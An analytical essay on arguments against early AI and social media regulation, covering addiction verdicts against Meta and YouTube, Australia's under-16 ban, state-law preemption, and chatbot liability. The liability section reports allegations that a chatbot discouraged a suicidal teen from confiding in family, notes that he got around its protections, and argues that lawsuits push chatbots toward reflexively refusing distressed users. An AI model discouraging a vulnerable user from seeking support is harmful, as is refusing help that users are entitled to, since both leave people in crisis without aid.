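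The companies are contesting both cases. The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July and YouTube followed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The New Mexico case went on to a second phase without a jury, and in August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. Meta told Source NM that it would appeal, and the state's attorney general expects the appeal to take months or years. The judge also ordered changes to the platforms, but Education Week (2026) reported that nobody yet knows how well those changes would protect young users' mental health.

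The Los Angeles verdict is about one person. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was "a substantial factor" in her injuries, which it could be even if other things contributed. Masnick thinks this standard is too loose for a plaintiff whose life was full of trauma, because nobody can separate the effects of Instagram from those of everything else. He has a point about the science, but a victim's existing vulnerability does not excuse a defendant in law, and a small average effect could conceal harm to a fragile teenager. The verdict is compatible with the National Academies' conclusion, since a product can injure K.G.M. without measurably changing the health of American teenagers as a whole.

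The New Mexico jury did not have to measure harm across a population either, because a company can mislead the public about a danger however many children it injures. Biedscheid went further, finding that New Mexico was in the midst of a teen mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause", according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. His finding covers the whole state and followed a trial, so it deserves more weight on this question than either jury's decision. But it rests on the evidence the parties presented and adds no new measurement, and we can't tell from the word "significant" how much of the crisis would disappear without Meta.

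### Whether "design" means speech

Masnick's main objection to the verdicts is legal. Section 230 protects platforms from most liability for what users post, so the plaintiffs sued over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era* (Bond, 2026) describes an earlier use of this strategy. In 2017 Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr after a former boyfriend used fake profiles to harass him. His lawyers called the app a defective product, but the courts dismissed his claims under Section 230.

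Masnick argues that design and content are inseparable. He imagines an Instagram with the same features on which every post is a video of paint drying. He says nobody would get addicted, so any harm must come from the posts, and choosing how to present posts is an editorial decision. If courts treat such decisions as product defects, he expects lawyers to sue small forums over their notifications and blogs over their comment sections. A hobbyist, unlike Meta, could not afford a trial like the one in Los Angeles, which took six weeks.

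The New Mexico Department of Justice answers that it sued Meta over the company's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products, and over what Meta told the public, and that it deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher. Masnick's thought experiment shows that features do no harm without interesting content, but it does not refute the Department's argument, because the content might also do much less harm without the features. A fairer test would keep the posts the same and change the feed. The cases of Nesi's patients show why it is so hard to separate the effects of content from those of design, since other people wrote the posts about suicide and the platform's software kept supplying them.

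Masnick's argument about encryption is stronger. In 2023 Meta decided to encrypt Facebook Messenger end to end, so that only the sender and recipient can read a message, and New Mexico used that decision as evidence against the company. The state argued that encryption hid predators from the police and asked the court to protect minors from encrypted communications that shield "bad actors". Masnick replies that the same encryption protects billions of people from stalkers, thieves and repressive governments. Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, which accepts only parts of the argument against the verdicts, calls the treatment of encryption the most alarming part of the New Mexico case.

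Masnick also predicts that companies will stop letting employees write down safety concerns, because lawyers for both sets of plaintiffs used such documents in court. If he is right, the lawsuits could make it harder to find out what social media does to children. He is less convincing when he says that TikTok and Snap settled the Los Angeles case because of the cost of a trial. Pixel Envy's *A Different Perspective on the 'Design Choices' Social Media Company Verdicts* says it is just as plausible that they expected to lose.

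The EFF, a digital rights group that is also critical of Meta, says the verdicts do not quite set a legal precedent. A jury's decision does not bind other courts, so Masnick's predictions depend largely on the appeals.

### Australia's ban

Australia has gone further than the American courts. Since 10 December 2025, its law has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that don't can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty.

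Australia's eSafety Commissioner surveyed about 800 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents before the ban and again three months into it. The share of children with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, according to the regulator's *Early days, early insights* (2026). The share using a platform at all, with or without an account, fell less, from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Sleep, self-esteem, distress and well-being did not change.

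Too few children left social media for the survey to show that it was never the problem, though critics of the ban might read the result that way. Even if everyone who gave up an account had improved by half a standard deviation, far more than in any of the experiments, the average would have moved by only about 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily go undetected in a survey of 800 children. The survey also had no comparison group of children outside the ban. The figures are much more informative about enforcement. Half of the children who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

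*Why Bans Fail*, a University of Chicago working paper by Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), estimated how many teenagers were obeying Australia's social media ban. It found that 63.8 per cent of Australians aged 14 and 15 had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1 per cent of those aged 16 to 18, whom the ban does not cover. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms as much as the older one, about 27 per cent were complying.

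They expect that share to fall. In a second survey they asked teenagers how many of their peers would have to stop before they would stop too, and those under the ban answered 69 per cent on average. From the answers, the researchers could count how many teenagers would be willing to comply at any given level of compliance. Compliance is stable only where the share willing to comply equals the share complying, which happened at about 18 per cent. At 27 per cent, some of those complying see too few others doing the same and have a reason to go back. The estimate rests on hypothetical answers from about 90 teenagers, so the exact figure is uncertain. Bursztyn heads a company that makes digital wellness tools, and Duckworth advises it and holds shares in it. They state that the company had no role in the research.

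Bursztyn and colleagues did ask about well-being. Teenagers who had stopped using the platforms reported less pressure to check their phones and more good time with family and friends, but also more boredom and more trouble keeping up with friends. The researchers call these findings only suggestive, because the teenagers who chose to comply may already have differed from the rest. Boredom and lost contact are drawbacks of the kind Masnick warns about. They might shrink if most teenagers left together, but so far far too few have left in Australia to test that. The regulator plans further surveys up to two years after the ban began, which could provide more evidence about harm if the platforms remove many more accounts.

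## Why they oppose early AI rules

Critics of early AI rules worry more about what happens when companies obey them, though Australia's ban shows that a rule can also fail because people ignore it. Andreessen expects censorship and protected monopolies, Thierer expects builders to give up, and Masnick expects companies to protect themselves from lawsuits at their users' expense.

### Rules on content

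Andreessen calls the spread of content rules "an inevitability". He thinks the stakes are higher with AI than with social media because AI is likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world". If people learn, work and deal with officials through AI systems, whoever sets the rules for those systems' output will have far more influence than social network moderators ever had.

But much of what Congress is now considering has little to do with speech. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon does not require deciding which opinions it may express. Alan Jacobs, in his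 notes on Andreessen's essay, doubts that the people who fear AI are the same people who want speech codes. He adds that if the possibility of abuse were enough to rule out a law, there could be no laws.

"Inevitability" is also too strong. In January 2025 Meta, where Andreessen sits on the board, ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hate speech. The record better supports the weaker claim that politicians of any party will pressure whoever controls a popular source of information. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Such pressure is a good reason to keep safety rules separate from rules about opinions, but not to go without them.

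### Who gains from regulation

Andreessen also expects large companies to turn whatever rules Congress writes to their own advantage. He borrows the economists' model of "Baptists and bootleggers", named after American alcohol prohibition in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal drink. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI disaster, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their software for anyone to use. He thinks the bootleggers get the rules they want even when the Baptists are right about the danger.

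Andreessen's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", he writes, but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. However, several of them had already grown by buying failing rivals in 2008. Andreessen also does not try to separate growth caused by the law from growth that happened after it for other reasons.

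State legislation provides better evidence for his worry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Rules that the big laboratories already follow cost them little and could burden a newcomer. But compromise among legislators would produce the same result, and a practice may be common because it is sensible.

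Andreessen's model also applies to his own firm. A venture capital firm with stakes in AI start-ups gains if the law leaves them alone, just as a large laboratory gains if the law shuts them out. In August 2025 a16z was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light AI rules. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites a Forbes profile of a $150 million lobbying fight over state AI laws, in which Carson's group, ARI, is a dominant force on the other side, funded by donors concerned about AI safety. Andreessen himself says that impugning people's motives is not enough, which also holds for critics who impugn his.

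Andreessen does accept one common fear, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile states. But hacking, theft and making biological weapons are already crimes, and he knew of no proposed misuse that was legal. If someone identifies a new misuse, he writes, "we ban that use". He also wants governments and companies to use AI for defence, such as protecting computer networks or detecting biological threats.

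Criminal law mostly punishes people afterwards, which does little for the victims of a biological attack. Thierer's exception for irreversible and catastrophic harms seems to cover that case, so the two men's principles may lead to different policies. Defensive AI helps only if somebody installs it in time, and a defence against a new disease may take months to reach people.

Minnesota has tried something close to Andreessen's advice about new misuses. In 2026 it banned AI "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to pictures that did not show them. Elon Musk's xAI sued on free speech grounds in July, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the Justice Department had filed in support of the company. In September a judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because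 xAI had waited three months to sue, and the company appealed. Minnesota's law applies to the supplier of the tool, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, whereas Andreessen's essay is about prosecuting the people who misuse AI and leaves unclear when their suppliers should share the blame.

### Permissionless innovation and state laws

Thierer worries that requiring approval before launch would keep some companies from ever starting. A developer would have to pay for lawyers, audits and delay before finding out whether anyone wants the product. A large company can spread those costs over millions of customers, but a start-up can't. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, told a House subcommittee that Europe had devastated its digital economy by regulating first, whereas America tries things first.

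He thinks conflicting state laws would multiply the costs. When he testified in September 2025, more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending across the country, and they defined basic terms differently, in some cases even "artificial intelligence". He also expects companies to build one product for the whole country that complies with the strictest large state's laws, so California or New York would in effect legislate for everybody.

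Thierer would prefer that Congress preempt such laws. Because he doubted that Congress could agree on how to do this, he offered a fallback in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). Congress would temporarily block new AI-specific rules, both federal and state. The pause would give small firms room to grow and let policymakers find out which problems needed new rules. Existing laws, such as those on civil rights, deceptive practices and product recalls, would still apply.

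Thierer accepts more regulation than his slogans suggest. In his testimony, he said the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation should oversee the safety of the most advanced models, and that Congress could give them more authority and money. He said Congress could also consider transparency requirements and "tailored liability rules". He would let states keep using general laws against harmful uses of AI and set rules for its use in policing, schools and elections, but he would stop them from regulating advanced models or requiring audits for algorithmic bias.

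Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, opposed preemption at the same hearing. Richards (2025), in *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*, credited the states with requiring websites to have privacy policies and companies to tell people about data breaches. Without such laws, he argued, people would still be afraid to give out their credit card details online. He therefore attributes part of the American internet industry's success to state laws, whereas Thierer attributes that success to lawmakers' restraint. Neither tests his explanation. Thierer compares America with Europe, but Europe also has less venture capital and a market divided by language, which could also explain the difference.

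Both men think it is too early to know what the final rules should be. Thierer concludes that states should wait, while Richards concludes that Congress should let states experiment. Richards has the better argument about learning, because a moratorium would show lawmakers what AI does without new rules but not how any particular rule works. Thierer replies that states are poor laboratories if one of them sets the rule for all. Whether one state can do that depends on whether companies can adapt a product to each state. They can probably adapt a chatbot's age check, but they can hardly train a model differently for each state, so his argument is much stronger against state rules on training.

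His precedents raise another doubt because they support Carson's fear that legal protection for a young industry will remain after the industry matures. Congress restricted state taxes on internet access and online commerce in 1998 and made the restriction permanent in 2016. It limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight in 2004, and that limit lasts until 2028.

Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, reject the complaint about conflicting laws altogether. They note that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local rules, and that AI companies already comply with stricter ones in Europe. This is a good answer to large companies, but not to a start-up with no legal department. Lawmakers can deal with that problem by regulating only the largest developers. The Senate draft that Stan described would cover only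 models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them.

### The fight over preemption

Congress has so far refused to pass a moratorium on state AI regulation. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz put a ten-year ban on such regulation into a budget bill. LawAI, a legal research group, describes the ban as a plan to replace the states' AI-specific laws with "essentially nothing". Sanders and Schneier recall that seventeen Republican governors objected and that the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn led the campaign against it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Republicans later considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill but dropped the idea.

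In December 2025 Trump tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". The optimists disagree about the order. *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal*, published on Masnick's site Techdirt, mostly agrees with Thierer that a single federal solution would be better than conflicting state ones. But it insists that only Congress can override state law, and cites the order's own admission that the administration "must act with the Congress".

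Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains why the lawsuits may also fail. Under the dormant commerce clause doctrine, courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against trade between states or burden it too heavily. If a law does not discriminate, a challenger has to show that the burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's animal welfare rules for pork, although they affected farmers across the country. The essay also argues that online companies can now tailor their services to each state. Techdirt adds that if the administration won on this theory, the precedent could also invalidate state laws on age verification and social media, including many that Republicans support.

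Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In Congress, preemption became part of a bargain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte presents as a risk-based national framework. It would require safety frameworks and outside checks on advanced models while overriding state safeguards. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and to the lack of a whistleblower channel. The Senate draft would also override state laws, but the negotiators had not published a text by mid-September.

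Then the Democrats won both houses in the November midterms. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create. Senate Democrats are debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026). State AI laws remain in force unless a court blocks them. Any deal in the new Congress will probably include much more federal regulation than a moratorium would have.

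### Liability and suicidal users

*More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, published on Masnick's site Techdirt, makes a different argument, about lawsuits. It builds on an article by the law professor Jess Miers and her student Ray Yeh. California now requires chatbot providers to have a protocol for preventing "the production of suicidal ideation", and a provider may be liable if someone later links a conversation to harm. Providers cannot tell in advance which conversations those will be, since even specialists often fail to predict suicide, and about half of the people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent to their doctors in the preceding weeks. The safest course for the company is therefore to give the number of the US crisis line, 988, at any sign of distress, or to end the conversation.

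Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 conversations with distressed users leads to a lawsuit that costs the company $5 million. Each such conversation then has an expected cost of $50, far more than the company earns from it. The help that other users receive does not appear in the company's accounts, so it has a financial incentive to refuse all distressed users unless refusals also lead to lawsuits.

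Masnick made the point about hotlines himself in April 2026 on *Age Against the Machine*, a Ctrl-Alt-Speech podcast he recorded with Miers. He accepts that 988 helps people who call it, but he worries that someone may become less willing to call if a chatbot suddenly switches to corporate language and pushes the number at them.

Techdirt also argues that defensive chatbots would deprive users of valuable help. In a survey of people aged 12 to 21, 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and more than 92 per cent of those said it had helped. In a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide.

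Those are self-reports, as Techdirt acknowledges, and the Replika data are several years old. People may call advice helpful because it was agreeable, and a survey of users cannot include anyone who died. The figures also don't show what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. Masnick rightly asks for better evidence from people who blame Instagram for teenage depression. By the same standard, the survey and the Replika study leave the benefits of chatbots plausible but unproven.

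The lawsuits concern cases that went terribly wrong. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility.

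Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* points out that Raine had reportedly sought help before he turned to ChatGPT, and that he got around several of its protections. Those facts matter to the question of what caused his death. But if his parents' allegations are true, OpenAI did not need to predict anything, because the warnings were in the conversations. Unpredictability is a much stronger argument when users hide their intentions. The settlements do not resolve the question, since a company may settle a case it expects to win.

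So far the large companies' behaviour has not fit this argument. The same Techdirt essay concedes that new laws do not seem to have stopped Google and OpenAI from improving their models, and it cites a survey that found many chatbots notably better at recognising suicidal intent. OpenAI announced parental controls within weeks of the Raine lawsuit. Public criticism may have mattered as much as the threat of damages, but liability has evidently not made improvement impossible. The essay predicts that this will change as lawsuits multiply, especially for small companies such as Nomi, whose chatbots stay in character during sensitive conversations. It says California's law requires chatbots to break character.

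Techdirt has a stronger case against a New York bill that would ban chatbots from discussions "suited for licensed professionals". Read literally, that could cover most questions about health or law. The site instead proposes a targeted liability shield modelled on Section 230. A commenter on the Techdirt essay about Raine objected that Section 230 protects careless companies as well as careful ones. Limiting the shield to companies that follow recognised suicide-prevention practice would answer much of that objection, though courts would have to decide which companies had followed it.

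### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 bill would instead remove Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, think it already doesn't protect AI output. *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, a Techdirt article reprinted in Above the Law, agrees with Miers that it does. Courts have applied Section 230 to the summaries that search engines generate from other people's pages, and Techdirt sees no clear line between those and a chatbot's answers.

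The essay's practical argument is about legal costs. If someone sues over a false AI summary, Section 230 lets the company get the case dismissed early. Without it, the company might still win because it did not know the statement was false, but only after an expensive exchange of evidence or even a trial. Google can afford that, but a start-up may not be able to.

A second reprint on Above the Law criticizes the bill's drafting. The bill would lift immunity whenever the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision" of generative AI. Its definition of generative AI might include autocomplete or a grammar checker. If someone posted a defamatory message on Facebook with an unrelated AI picture attached, the victim could try to sue Meta. The bill also covers claims under state law, so hostile states could write new liability rules for any service that uses AI.

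These are good objections to the wording, but Congress could narrow it. The harder case is a chatbot that answers an innocent question with a made-up, damaging claim about a real person. Unlike a defamatory post, the claim has no human author, and the user did nothing wrong, so immunity for the AI company could leave the victim with nobody to sue.
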